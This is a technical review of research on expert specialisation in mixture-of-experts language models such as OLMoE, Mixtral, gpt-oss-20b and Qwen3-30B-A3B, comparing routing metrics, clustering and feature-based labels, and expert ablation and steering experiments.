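Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2, and a corpus contains equal amounts of text from six domains. Four experts can form six pairs, so the router can send each domain's tokens to a different pair. The table shows the percentage of each domain's tokens that go to each expert.

| Domain | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
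| Law | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Code | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Fiction | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Sport | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Cookery | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Activation profiles separate these domains. Two texts from the same domain have identical profiles, texts from domains that share an expert have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and texts from domains with no shared expert have a similarity of 0. Grouping the profiles into six clusters would match the domain labels exactly, with an adjusted Rand index of 1. But no expert belongs to a single domain, because each one is equally active in three. Expert 1, for example, processes law, medicine and code.

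The four-expert layer in the first section had no dedicated experts either, but its routing differed between domains by only ten percentage points. Here, routing depends on domain as strongly as possible, yet the domain can be identified only from the pair of experts chosen, not from either expert alone. Real layers have far more combinations. OLMoE's router can choose from about 4.4 billion sets of eight experts in each layer, so it could give thousands of subjects their own sets without dedicating any expert to one subject.

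### Reach, intake and preference

In this example, expert 1 receives 100% of legal tokens, but only 33% of the tokens it receives are legal. Studies of expert specialisation use both kinds of percentage, so it helps to name them. Let $n_{e,d}$ be the number of tokens from domain $d$ that go to expert $e$, $N_d$ the number of tokens in the domain, and $n_e$ the number of tokens that the expert receives from all domains. Then

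$$\text{reach} = \frac{n_{e,d}}{N_d}, \qquad \text{intake share} = \frac{n_{e,d}}{n_e}$$

With 100 tokens per domain, expert 1 receives 300 tokens, including all 100 from law, so its reach for law is 100/100 and its intake share for law is 100/300. An expert is domain-dedicated if it has a high intake share for a single domain.

The intake share depends on how much of the corpus each domain makes up. Dividing by that proportion gives the expert's preference for the domain. If $N$ is the total number of tokens in the corpus,

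$$\text{preference} = \frac{n_{e,d}/n_e}{N_d/N} = \frac{n_{e,d}/N_d}{n_e/N}$$

A preference of 1 means that the domain makes up the same share of the expert's tokens as of the corpus. For expert 1 and law, the preference is 2, calculated as either 33% divided by 17% or 100% divided by 50%.

In the right-hand form of the equation, reach can't exceed 100% and an evenly loaded expert processes k/E of all tokens, so its preference can't exceed E/k. The limit is 2 in the example, 4 in Mixtral, 8 in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, and 16 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If law makes up 5% of a corpus, an evenly loaded Mixtral expert can draw at most 20% of its tokens from law, whatever the router has learned. If a domain is narrow enough, balanced routing makes it impossible for any expert to be dedicated to it.

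### From Mixtral to OLMoE

In 2024, Mixtral's developers compared how the model used its eight experts per layer on different subsets of the Pile, such as arXiv papers and GitHub code. According to Lasy and colleagues, the developers were surprised to find no obvious patterns by topic and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than subject. OpenMoE, another early open model, led to a similar conclusion. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite both models as evidence that routing depends on surface properties such as token identity rather than on domains as people understand them.

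A router that responds mainly to individual tokens tends to send "the" to the same expert in a contract as in a medical report, so an expert is unlikely to process only one subject.

The OLMoE paper defines domain specialisation as what this report calls reach, and measures it in both OLMoE and Mixtral. In Mixtral, every expert received close to 25% of the tokens from every domain, which is the share that even routing gives when each token goes to two of eight experts. An expert with the same reach in every domain has a preference of 1 for each of them, so none of Mixtral's experts is dedicated to a domain by any of these measures.

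In OLMoE, many experts received far more or far less than the even share of 12.5%. The first expert in the first layer received nearly 100% of arXiv tokens. Expert use was much more balanced on C4, a broad collection of web pages. Both models were measured with the same formula, so a difference in definitions can't explain the contrast between them. Differences in training, discussed in the previous section, might explain it.

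The first expert's high reach does not make it an arXiv expert, because the share of its tokens that come from arXiv also depends on how much of the corpus is arXiv. If it received all arXiv tokens and 12.5% of the tokens from every other domain, arXiv would supply 7% of its tokens in a corpus that is 1% arXiv and 89% in a corpus that is half arXiv.

The developers also looked at which words went to which experts in layer 7, counting only the top-ranked expert for each token. One expert favoured religious words like "Jesus", "Holy" and "Quran". Another favoured family terms like "brother" and "daughter", and was among the three most active experts in that layer on books. A third favoured measurements like "sq" and "GHz", and was active on both GitHub and arXiv. An expert may therefore look like a book expert because books contain many family terms, and it may receive the same terms when they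 occur in a court ruling.

These word statistics have the same limitation as reach. They measure what share of a word's occurrences goes to an expert, but not what share of the expert's tokens that word makes up. A rare word can go to one expert every time and still be a tiny fraction of that expert's tokens.

### Preferences across the Pile

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, a newer model with 32 experts per layer and k = 4. They ran the model on about 10 million tokens from 16 Pile subsets, including scientific, legal, code and web text, and computed each expert's preference for each subset in layers 4, 12 and 20.

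Most preferences were close to 1. Some of the randomly chosen experts in the plots had strong spikes on particular subsets, such as GitHub or arXiv, but these were exceptions. If each subset had its own experts, most preferences would be near 0 and a few would be very high, so the results are good evidence that the experts in these layers are not divided among the Pile's subsets.

They are weaker evidence against there being a few dedicated experts. A distribution centred on 1 can include some experts with very different preferences, and the plots cap values above 4. The number of subsets also matters. If the 16 subsets were equally large, each would make up 6.25% of the corpus. With a maximum preference of 8, an evenly loaded expert could then draw at most half of its tokens from one subset, even if it received every token in that subset.

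A fairer test would also combine related subsets, because an expert that processed both arXiv papers and medical abstracts could count as a science expert. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that a model's own domains may not match the Pile's subsets, although they expect many plausible domains to correlate with at least some of them.

Profiles can be informative even when preferences are close to 1. The expert in an earlier example handled 16% of the tokens in legal texts and 12.5% in most others. Its preference for law is only about 1.28, but the difference can still be detected in the profile of a long text.

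### A standing committee of experts

*The Illusion of Specialization* goes further and argues that a small group of experts dominates routing in every domain. It studies OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects, sorted into nine domains. For each domain, it averages the routing weights and ranks the experts. Experts that rank in the top k in more than 80% of the domains are candidates for the "standing committee". The committee consists of the candidates with the best trade-offs between a high average rank and a stable rank.

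The committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5% of the routing weight in a layer. This maximum occurred in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the committee was experts 4, 14, 47 and 61. Committee experts do not belong to any single one of the nine domains.

However, the study by default records routing only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words, such as "Answer:", which could lead to similar routing whatever the subject. Several reported figures fit this explanation. In OLMoE, only about 12% to 20% of the experts in a layer were typically in use across all the questions, while a single token uses 12.5%. On ordinary web text, OLMoE distributes tokens across experts much more evenly.

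The study's measure of inequality supports the same conclusion. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and approaches 1 when one expert in a large pool receives all of it. If every prompt selected the same k of the E experts with equal weights, the coefficient would be 1 − k/E. The next table compares this value with the measured average.

| Model | k and E | 1 − k/E | Measured Gini coefficient |
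|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The measured values are only slightly higher than those for a fixed set of k experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* interprets the high value for Qwen3-30B-A3B as a sign that a few experts dominate more in larger pools, but most of the increase follows from the larger E.

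A second experiment ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, sorted into four language groups. The committees were again small, but most of their members were different. In layer 19, the committee was experts 4, 6, 22 and 25, and only expert 4 had also been in the exam-question committee. Across the 14 reported layers, 8 of the 28 committee members also belonged to the exam-question committee for the same layer. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one member in total. Some experts seem to be active on very different kinds of text, but most of a committee's membership depends on the texts used.

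Routing can carry domain information even when domains share experts. Before looking for a committee, the method computes a silhouette score for each domain's routing vectors and keeps only the domains whose vectors form sufficiently compact and separate groups. The committee's experts are therefore shared by domains that can be distinguished by their routing.

Finding a committee of a few experts does not show what the other 60 or 120 experts in a layer do. *The Illusion of Specialization* suggests that they handle domain knowledge, but it also reports that chemical symbols, biomedical identifiers and financial jargon go to many different experts depending on context. This routing does not suggest that chemistry has one dedicated expert and finance another.

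### Scores that look at one domain at a time

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, answer their title's question with a yes. They first estimate how much each token in a domain's texts affects the model's prediction error, and call the most influential 15% to 50% of tokens domain-specific. They then score each expert by

$$g(e) = P(e \mid D) \left[ P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e) \right]$$

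where $P(e \mid D)$ is the expert's reach for domain $D$, and the other two probabilities are the shares of domain-specific and common tokens among the tokens it receives. An expert that receives 40% of mathematical tokens, 60% of them domain-specific, scores 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.08.

All of these quantities come from texts in a single domain. An expert that handles numbers and negations in every subject could score highly in mathematics, biology and law. The score therefore identifies experts that are active on influential tokens, but does not measure whether they are less active in other domains.

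Do and colleagues tested the score by multiplying the routing weight of the top-scoring mathematics expert by 3 in ten models with 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. Accuracy on a sample of mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose in all ten, by 3% to 45% of its original value. They conclude that every model has at least one expert for mathematics.

The improvement supports this conclusion only if it depends on choosing a mathematics expert. The main experiments include no comparison with random experts or with the top-scoring experts for other subjects, but they do include one with RICE, a method that boosts experts associated with reasoning instead of a subject. In gpt-oss-120b, RICE raised accuracy on chemistry questions from 50.2% to 78.0%, while boosting the chemistry experts raised it to 79.2%. Much of the improvement from boosting the chemistry experts may therefore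 not depend on their association with chemistry.

The results for biology in gpt-oss-20b are also erratic. Boosting 20 biology experts raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, but boosting 5 or 10 lowered it to about 73%. Do and colleagues recommend boosting about 1% of a model's experts, which would be 8 of the 768 in this model, between the two numbers that lowered accuracy. Multiplying the weights of the 20 experts by 0.1 gave 77.0% accuracy, the same as multiplying them by 10. If those experts supplied the model's knowledge of biology, reducing their influence should have lowered accuracy.

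The *DBES* benchmark also includes a score that looks at one domain at a time. Wang and colleagues define routing specialisation as the divergence between a domain's expert use and perfectly even use, averaged over layers. If $q_e$ is the share of a domain's selections that go to expert $e$, the divergence for one layer is

$$\sum_{e=1}^{E} q_e \ln (E q_e)$$

This can be high even if all domains use the same experts. The benchmark therefore has a separate score, domain isolation, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a domain's profile and those of the other domains. The next table shows the measures in this section for three layers, each with four experts and k = 2. The domains are equally common in each layer, and the figures for single experts cover only experts that the router uses.

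| Routing | Reach | Largest intake share | Highest preference | Divergence from even use | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six domains, each with a different pair | 100% | 33% | 2 | 0.69 | 0.6 |
| Six domains, all using experts 1 and 2 | 100% | 17% | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two domains, each with two experts of its own | 100% | 100% | 2 | 0.69 | 1 |

Reach and divergence are the same in all three layers, even though only the last layer has dedicated experts. Preference separates the shared pair from the other two layers, but doesn't distinguish experts that serve three domains from experts that serve one. An isolation of exactly 1 for every domain would mean that no two domains share an expert, but intermediate values are harder to interpret.

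Real models have intermediate isolation scores. In *DBES*, isolation across nine datasets ranged from 0.44 to 0.64 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, close to the 0.6 of the six-pair layer, and from 0.22 to 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1. Wang and colleagues describe the Qwen models as modular and DeepSeek-R1 as more distributed. The scores support a difference in degree but do not show that the Qwen models have experts for single domains.

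Divergence and isolation can also move in opposite directions. On one of the two coding datasets, divergence was 0.44 in Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 0.64 in Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length. Isolation was 0.54 in the first model and 0.41 in the second. Compared with the Instruct model, the Thinking model used its experts less evenly on code, but its pattern of expert use on code was more similar to its pattern in other domains.

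### Superposed specialisation

Lasy and colleagues hypothesise that specialisation is superposed, on the grounds that text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts, so each expert has to cover several. An expert with a coherent domain would cover related categories, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under superposed specialisation, it might cover unrelated ones, such as C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, which appear together in one of their automatically generated expert descriptions.

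They offer a theoretical reason to expect odd combinations. Features that often occur together would interfere with each other if the same expert had to process both. Preprocessor directives and spices rarely appear in the same text, so one expert can handle both with little interference. They add that load balancing over small batches, discussed in the previous section, also encourages odd combinations.

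In their test, outlined in the section on clustering, Lasy and colleagues counted how many clusters of meaning an expert's most predictive sparse autoencoder features occupy. They assigned each feature to at most one expert, kept the 20 strongest features for each expert, and used k-means to sort the feature descriptions into about 50 clusters.

An expert with one coherent domain should occupy a single cluster. If chance alone spread the 20 features over 50 equally large clusters, the expected number would be

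$$50 \left[ 1 - \left( \frac{49}{50} \right)^{20} \right] \approx 16.6$$

The measured averages were 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b. Experts are therefore much more varied than the pure-domain prediction but more coherent than the random prediction. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence for superposed specialisation with some remaining thematic coherence.

The number of occupied clusters is a poor measure of how the features are distributed among them. An expert with ten features about law and one on each of ten other subjects would occupy 11 clusters, and so would an expert with about two features on each of 11 subjects. Only the first has an obvious main theme. Reporting the share of features in the largest cluster would distinguish them.

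The prediction of one cluster is also very strict. With about 50 clusters, contracts, court procedure and legal citations might each have their own, so an expert devoted entirely to law could have features in all three. The value of 16.6 for random assignment may also be wrong, because clusters of real descriptions are unlikely to be equally large. If five clusters each held 10% of the features and the other 45 shared the rest equally, the expected number of clusters would be 13.4. Shuffling the features among experts and counting again would give a better baseline.

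Lasy and colleagues also tested whether descriptions of experts could predict routing. One language model described each expert, and another used the description to judge whether the expert was active on a marked passage. In gpt-oss-20b, descriptions based on 45 features had an average F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.42 for descriptions written directly from passages that activated the expert. Always predicting that the expert was active would score 0.26. The score rose each time they used more features, from 1 up to 45, so a single feature captures only part of what an expert receives. But even 45 features leave much of the routing unexplained, and several of them may belong to the same broad subject.

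### Experts with recognisable themes

Zhuo and colleagues reached a more favourable view of specialisation in November 2026 by studying what experts contribute instead of when routers select them. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because this output is a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, the strength of each active feature splits exactly into one part per expert:

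$$f_i = \sum_{e \in S} p_e \, w_i \cdot F_e(h) + b_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction the autoencoder uses to detect feature $i$, and $b_i$ is a constant. Zhuo and colleagues say that an expert dominates a feature if it supplies, on average, at least a fifth of the feature's strength.

In layer 30, 62% of the roughly one million features had exactly one dominant expert. The researchers had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 of the features that each expert dominated, then label each expert from the most frequent words in those descriptions. The labels include "Java and Android programming", "coordinate and Euclidean geometry" and "legal documents and proceedings".

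For four experts, GPT-5.5 also judged how many of the descriptions fitted the expert's theme. The last column gives the result for a random sample of features that other experts dominate.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its features | Share of other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
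| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These large differences suggest that some experts have themes narrower than the usual domain labels. For example, most studies would count both Java and front-end development as code. GPT-5.5 sorted the experts into 11 groups, three of which are text form, language, and entities and identifiers, rather than subjects. These three groups contain 36 of the 128 experts, including ones for punctuation and corrupted characters.

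About a dozen of the 128 labels join themes with no obvious connection, as superposed specialisation predicts. Expert 72 is labelled "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", expert 111 "Python competitive programming and Star Wars", and expert 3 "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". The grouping hides such combinations because it places experts 72 and 111 under computing.

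The labels probably understate the variety. GPT-5.5 was told to use at most nine words, focus on the most frequent terms, and not worry about covering the rest. Zhuo and colleagues report theme shares for only four experts, all chosen as examples. The autoencoder did not capture 25% of the variance in the layer's output, and it may split one concept into several features, which would inflate that concept's share.

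Most importantly, the percentages count features, not tokens, so a feature active on a million tokens counts as much as one active on a hundred. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an evenly loaded expert processes 6.25% of all tokens. If Java made up 1% of the corpus, expert 50 could draw at most 16% of its tokens from Java, even if it received all of them. It could still be a Java expert in Zhuo and colleagues' sense if it contributed little on the other 84%. Across layer 30, contributions were much more concentrated than routing weights. The largest contributor to an active feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions on average, while the largest routing weight averaged 23%.

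### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Much of the disagreement arises because "specialised" refers to different quantities. An expert can receive nearly every arXiv token, receive most of its tokens from other domains, and still be the main source of several features of scientific writing. Such an expert would be specialised by OLMoE's measure and by Zhuo and colleagues', but would not be domain-dedicated. The positive answer from Do and colleagues also rests largely on their definition, because an expert can meet it while being just as active in every other domain.

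Whether an expert appears to belong to a single domain also depends on how broadly the domains are defined. One expert in OLMoE's layer 7 favours "pills", "generic", "login", "password" and "Essay". These words have little in common by subject, which suggests several superposed specialisations, but all of them are typical of web spam, which could count as a single domain. Similarly, broad labels can make experts on Java and web design both look like code experts, and narrow labels can make a law expert look like a mixture of contracts and court procedure.

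The results of Lasy and colleagues and of Zhuo and colleagues are less contradictory than they seem. In expert 76, 59% of features shared a theme, so a sample of 20 would contain about 12 on that theme. If those 12 fell into one cluster and the other 8 each fell into their own, the sample would occupy nine clusters, not far below the averages that Lasy and colleagues found. For expert 50, the same calculation gives about four clusters, so the clearest specialists in Qwen3-30B-A3B seem more coherent than a typical expert in OLMoE or gpt-oss-20b.

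That difference could be real. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so each expert can cover less. Lasy and colleagues cite earlier work in which routing became easier to interpret with many more experts. The contrast between OLMoE and Mixtral also reflects a difference between the models, since both results came from the same formula.

The evidence is mostly negative on the strict definition. None of these studies identifies an expert that draws more than half of its tokens from one subject, and balanced routing would usually prevent this for narrow subjects. The evidence is better for experts with a main theme alongside many minor ones. To measure how strong those themes are, a researcher could label individual tokens by both broad and narrow subject, weight the subjects equally, and report the largest share of each expert's tokens that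 comes from a single subject at each level. Running the same analysis on OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B would show whether experts become more coherent as their number grows.

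## What the experts compute

An activation profile records which experts ran. Even if it identifies a text's domain perfectly, it doesn't show what those experts did, so testing for functional specialisation requires examining an expert's output or changing it.

### What selection counts leave out

Suppose a router with k = 2 sends a legal token to experts 1 and 2, so both counts go up by one. Expert 1 has a routing weight of 0.9 and returns (0.1, 0), so it adds (0.09, 0) to the layer's output. Expert 2 has a weight of 0.1 and returns (0, 5), so it adds (0, 0.5). Expert 2's contribution is more than five times as large and points in a different direction, but adding up routing weights instead of counts would make expert 1 look more important.

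Counts also don't show what another expert would have returned for the same token. If expert 3 would also have returned (0, 5), it could have replaced expert 2 on this token.

Reading an expert's outputs reveals their size and direction, but only for the tokens that the router sent to it. Running all experts on the same inputs shows whether they respond differently. Removing or altering an expert gives the strongest evidence because it shows whether the model depends on that expert. Researchers still need to compare the damage with that from removing a control expert that the model uses equally often.

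### Reading what an expert writes

Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages that contained its largest contributions, measured by the length of its weighted output vector. To find which tokens the expert promotes, they used the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that converts the model's final hidden state into next-token scores. A language model then wrote a one-sentence label from the passages and the three most promoted tokens.

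Many of the labels describe narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE's layer 1 helps complete chemical names such as "glutamine", and one in layer 15 closes brackets in LaTeX. An expert in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B promotes likely continuations after words like "and". Other experts are closer to subject specialists, including one in OLMoE for patents and legal documents and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B for the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform fine-grained tasks, rather than acting as broad domain specialists or simple token processors.

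To compare each expert's input with its output, the researchers used k-means to sort the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of related tokens. They computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each expert's distribution over these clusters and the layer's average, once for the tokens the router sent to the expert and once for the tokens the expert's output promoted. In OLMoE, the divergence of the promoted tokens rose sharply in the late layers and was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. The researchers did not rely on the promoted tokens in early layers because the logit lens is inaccurate there.

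Herbst and colleagues take the gap between fine and broad clusters as evidence for narrow tasks, but splitting clusters into smaller ones can only raise this divergence or leave it unchanged. Suppose "court" and "contract" belong to one broad cluster, and the layer's experts promote each of them 5% of the time on average. An expert that promotes "court" 10% of the time and never promotes "contract" matches the average at the broad level but differs from it at the fine level. The gap therefore shows that experts are selective within broad groups of words, but an expert devoted to law could produce the same gap by favouring some legal words over others.

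They then wrote 20 prompts for each of 30 OLMoE experts. Each prompt contained a trigger word, on which the expert should be active according to its label, and a target word that it should promote. In most cases, the expert was either the largest contributor to the target's score in its layer or among the top eight. But OLMoE selects only eight experts per layer, so any selected expert with a positive contribution is in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not select the expert in 80% of cases. The labels thus predict routing on clear examples. The test attributes part of a prediction to an expert without removing it, so it can't show whether the prediction would change without that expert.

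Herbst and colleagues also argue that whole experts are easier to label because their individual neurons are cleaner than those of ordinary models. They looked for the neurons that best detected each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of code. One neuron was often enough in a mixture-of-experts model, while ordinary models needed several. However, they chose the best expert and layer for each concept, and OLMoE alone has more than a million expert neurons, which makes a good match more likely. Clean neurons also don't guarantee a coherent expert, since each of the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert could detect something unrelated to the others.

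### Why the same labels score 0.8 and 0.3

Herbst and colleagues tested each label by giving it to another language model along with 20 passages, ten in which the expert was active and ten in which other experts were. The model had to decide which passages fitted the label. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

Lasy and colleagues point out that always answering "active" would score 0.67 on this test. If a share $\pi$ of the passages is active, that strategy finds all of them with precision $\pi$, so its score is

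$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1 + \pi}$$

In Lasy and colleagues' test, only 15 of every 100 passages were active, which lowers this baseline to 0.26. Labels produced by Herbst and colleagues' method averaged 0.31 in OLMoE and 0.38 in gpt-oss-20b. For 19% of the OLMoE experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero. Lasy and colleagues' feature-based descriptions scored 0.60 in OLMoE and 0.49 in gpt-oss-20b.

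The different proportions of active and inactive passages explain part of the drop. If a scorer recognises 80% of active passages and wrongly accepts 20% of inactive ones, its F1 score is 0.80 when half the passages are active, but 0.55 when only 15% are. The passages also differed. Herbst and colleagues drew theirs from the expert's largest contributions and accepted a rough fit with the label. Lasy and colleagues included any passage with a token routed to the expert and required a match in context. They say the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

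The tests also measure different things. An OLMoE expert might process an eighth of all tokens but have a large effect on only a hundredth of them. A label could describe that hundredth correctly and still predict poorly when the router selects the expert. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the labels don't describe everything an expert receives, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe its largest effects. High scores on extreme examples provide little evidence about what the expert does on other tokens.

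### Running every expert on the same input

In *Beyond Routing*, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026) bypassed the router and ran every image through every expert in small vision models with about 46 million parameters. Each model has 4, 8 or 16 experts and normally selects two per image. Each expert is a stack of several layers, and the router chooses once per image, after a few layers that all images share.

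An expert's response to an image was the length of its output vector. In a test set with ten categories, one expert seemed to respond most to deer. In THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 kinds of object, the same expert responded most to grainy textures, which the deer photographs also had. Too narrow a set of labels can therefore make an expert that responds to one visual feature look like an expert for a category.

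Tangtartharakul and Storrs then used 66 properties, derived from people's judgements of which objects are alike, to predict the router's scores and the experts' responses. The table shows the property with the largest weight in each prediction for a model with four experts.

| Expert | Router score | Size of response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Houses and furnishings | Electronics and technology |
| 1 | Animals | Fine-grained patterns |
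| 2 | Houses and furnishings | Transport and movement |
| 3 | Animals | Animals |

Only expert 3 has the same leading property in both columns. The properties explained 42% to 54% of the variation in router scores but only 13% to 20% of the variation in responses, so the labels in the last column are much less complete. Router scores and response sizes had no linear relation in any expert.

This seems to conflict with Ahrac and colleagues' finding that, in language models, higher router scores correlate with stronger signals in an expert's input neurons. But those neurons receive the same hidden state as the router, whereas the vision experts process an image through several more layers before producing an output. The signals in an expert's input neurons can correlate with the router's score even if its final output does not.

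All four experts also separated pairs of image categories about equally well. A classifier could distinguish trucks from planes using the output of an expert that rarely received either. An expert whose outputs cluster by category therefore does not necessarily specialise in those categories.

An expert learns little from inputs that the router never sends it, so its response when forced to process them may be arbitrary and has no effect when the model runs normally. Studies should report results for selected and unselected inputs separately. These were also small image models, and their experts may behave differently from those in large language models.

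The same test is easy to set up in a language model. A researcher would save the hidden states of legal tokens as they enter a layer, run every expert on them, and compare the directions of the outputs. They would then replace a selected expert's output with an unselected expert's, keep the routing weight the same, and measure how much the model's predictions worsen.

### Removing or changing an expert

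There are two ways to remove an expert. Setting its output to zero shows how much worse the model performs without it. Preventing the router from selecting it makes the router choose the next-best expert, which shows whether another expert can replace it.

The control expert should match the removed one in how often the model uses it in each domain, and not only overall. Suppose two experts in a layer each process 20% of legal tokens and 10% of medical tokens. Removing expert A increases the prediction loss by 0.30 on law and 0.05 on medicine, and removing expert B increases it by 0.12 and 0.05. Both removals hurt law more, which is unsurprising since both experts run on more legal tokens. The part that is specific to A is the difference between the two gaps:

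$$(0.30 - 0.05) - (0.12 - 0.05) = 0.18$$

None of the following studies uses a control like this, so their results need more careful interpretation.

Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Lens*, tested whether DeepSeekMoE needs all six of the routed experts it selects for each token. Keeping only the one with the highest weight increased perplexity by 5%. They also compared the hidden state after adding only this expert's output with the hidden state after adding the outputs of all six, and found cosine similarities as high as 0.95.

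The similarity is weak evidence because both hidden states include the same running representation from earlier in the model. If that representation has length 10, and the top expert and the full group each add a vector of length 2 at right angles to it and to each other, the hidden states have a cosine similarity of 100/104, or 0.96, even though the two added vectors have a similarity of 0.

The small rise in perplexity is more informative because it measures the effect on predictions. It shows that the lower-ranked experts add little for a given token. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that developers could prune non-essential experts, but an expert that ranks sixth for one token may rank first for another. The result also doesn't show that the top expert is irreplaceable, because the researchers did not try keeping one of the other five instead.

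*What Gets Activated* examines Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE for "domain experts", which a domain uses often and with high certainty, and "driver experts", which strongly affect predictions. If $A$ is the share of a domain's inputs that activate an expert and $p$ is its weight among the selected experts, the domain score is

$$(1 - H) \, A$$

where $H$ is the average of $-p \log p$. The score treats a low $H$ as certainty, but $H$ is also low when the weight is tiny. With natural logarithms, an expert that is always selected scores 0.92 if its weight is 0.02 and only 0.63 if its weight is 0.4. Like Do and colleagues' score, this one also looks at only one domain at a time.

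The study finds driver experts by changing an expert's router score by one unit and measuring how much the model's output probabilities change. When it projects expert representations with t-SNE and then applies k-means, the driver experts form a compact group. The study interprets this as a sign that they share a function, but it gives no score for the clusters.

*What Gets Activated* gets its most direct evidence by multiplying the chosen experts' router scores by factors such as 1.2 or 0.8. On a test of recognising emotions in dialogue, boosting the driver experts raised Mixtral's accuracy from 51.4% to 56.9%. Weakening either the driver experts or the domain experts lowered it to 43% or 44%. But the study doesn't compare these changes with the effect of adjusting other heavily used experts. On mathematics, boosting domain experts gave the same accuracy as boosting driver experts, to four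 decimal places, in all three models, so those results can't distinguish the two kinds of expert.

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) changed single experts in small language models with 76 to 84 million parameters. Each layer has 1,024 tiny experts and makes 12 selections per token. The router represents tokens and experts as directions in a 64-dimensional space and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's. Each expert computes one number from the hidden state and uses it to scale one output vector. Because that vector is fixed, the logit lens can show which words an expert promotes without running any text through the model.

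By this method, about 15% of the experts have one clear theme, such as words for time or European capitals. Another 65% are moderately mixed. Ternovtsii and Bilak call the experts "monosemantic by construction", but the construction only ensures that each expert writes in one direction, not that the direction has one meaning.

| Change | Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the top expert in one layer for a prompt about a diagnosis | Probability of "brain" as the next word falls from 15.6% to 3.9% | None |
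| Block an expert for time words | Probability of time words falls by 34% | No change when blocking a random expert |
| Block an expert for place names | Probability of place names falls by 23% | No change when blocking a random expert |
| Rewrite the output vector of an expert for place names | Probability of place names falls by 46% | No change on unrelated prompts |
| Steer tokens towards an expert for time words | Probability of time words rises by a median of 321% over 44 prompts | None |

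The effects are large and mostly in the predicted category. The random experts match the targets in number but not in how often the router selects them. A random expert has only about a 1% chance of being among the 12 selected for a token, so blocking it would usually change nothing, whatever its function. Rewriting the place-name expert may also have had no effect on unrelated prompts because the router did not select it there. Blocking experts for numbers or for linking words like "moreover" had almost no effect, which Ternovtsii and Bilak attribute to the router rarely selecting them on the test prompts.

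Steering tests a broader part of the model, because moving a token towards one expert also moves it towards that expert's neighbours. Steering also worked with an ordinary linear router, raising the probability of place names by up to 293%, so the special router isn't needed to control experts, though it makes them easier to find.

These experiments are the best evidence here that changing one small unit can change the model's use of a particular kind of word. But kinds of word are not domains, and an expert in these models is about as simple as a single neuron in OLMoE, so the results are more informative about neurons than about full-sized experts.

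### Different neurons for different domains

Zhou and colleagues looked inside full-sized experts in six models. An expert's output is the sum of what its neurons write. If neuron $j$ in expert $e$ has activation $a_{e,j}(t)$ on token $t$ and writes along the vector $w_{e,j}$, then its importance for a set of texts is

$$I_{e,j} = \lVert w_{e,j} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_t \left[ p_e(t) \, a_{e,j}(t) \right]^2}$$

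where $p_e(t)$ is the expert's routing weight, or zero if the router did not select it. For example, suppose $w_{e,j}$ has length 2 and the expert runs on two tokens, with weights of 0.5 and 0.25. If the neuron's activations are 3 and 4, its importance is $2\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1^2}$, or about 3.6.

Importance thus measures a neuron's contribution by combining how often its expert runs, the weight that expert receives, and how strongly the neuron responds. It leaves out direction, so two equally important neurons may have opposite effects on a prediction.

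Zhou and colleagues selected the most important 6.25% of neurons in every layer for each of their nine groups of texts. Separate sets of documents from the same group shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model. Different groups shared 15% to 24%, and random selections would share about 6%.

Format accounts for some of the difference between groups. The next table gives averages over the six models and four selection rates, from 1% to 12.5% of neurons.

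| Texts compared | Neurons in common |
|---|---|
| Same subject or language, both multiple-choice | 67% |
| Same subject or language, both free generation | 61% |
| Same subject or language, different formats | 35% |
| All pairs of groups | 17% |

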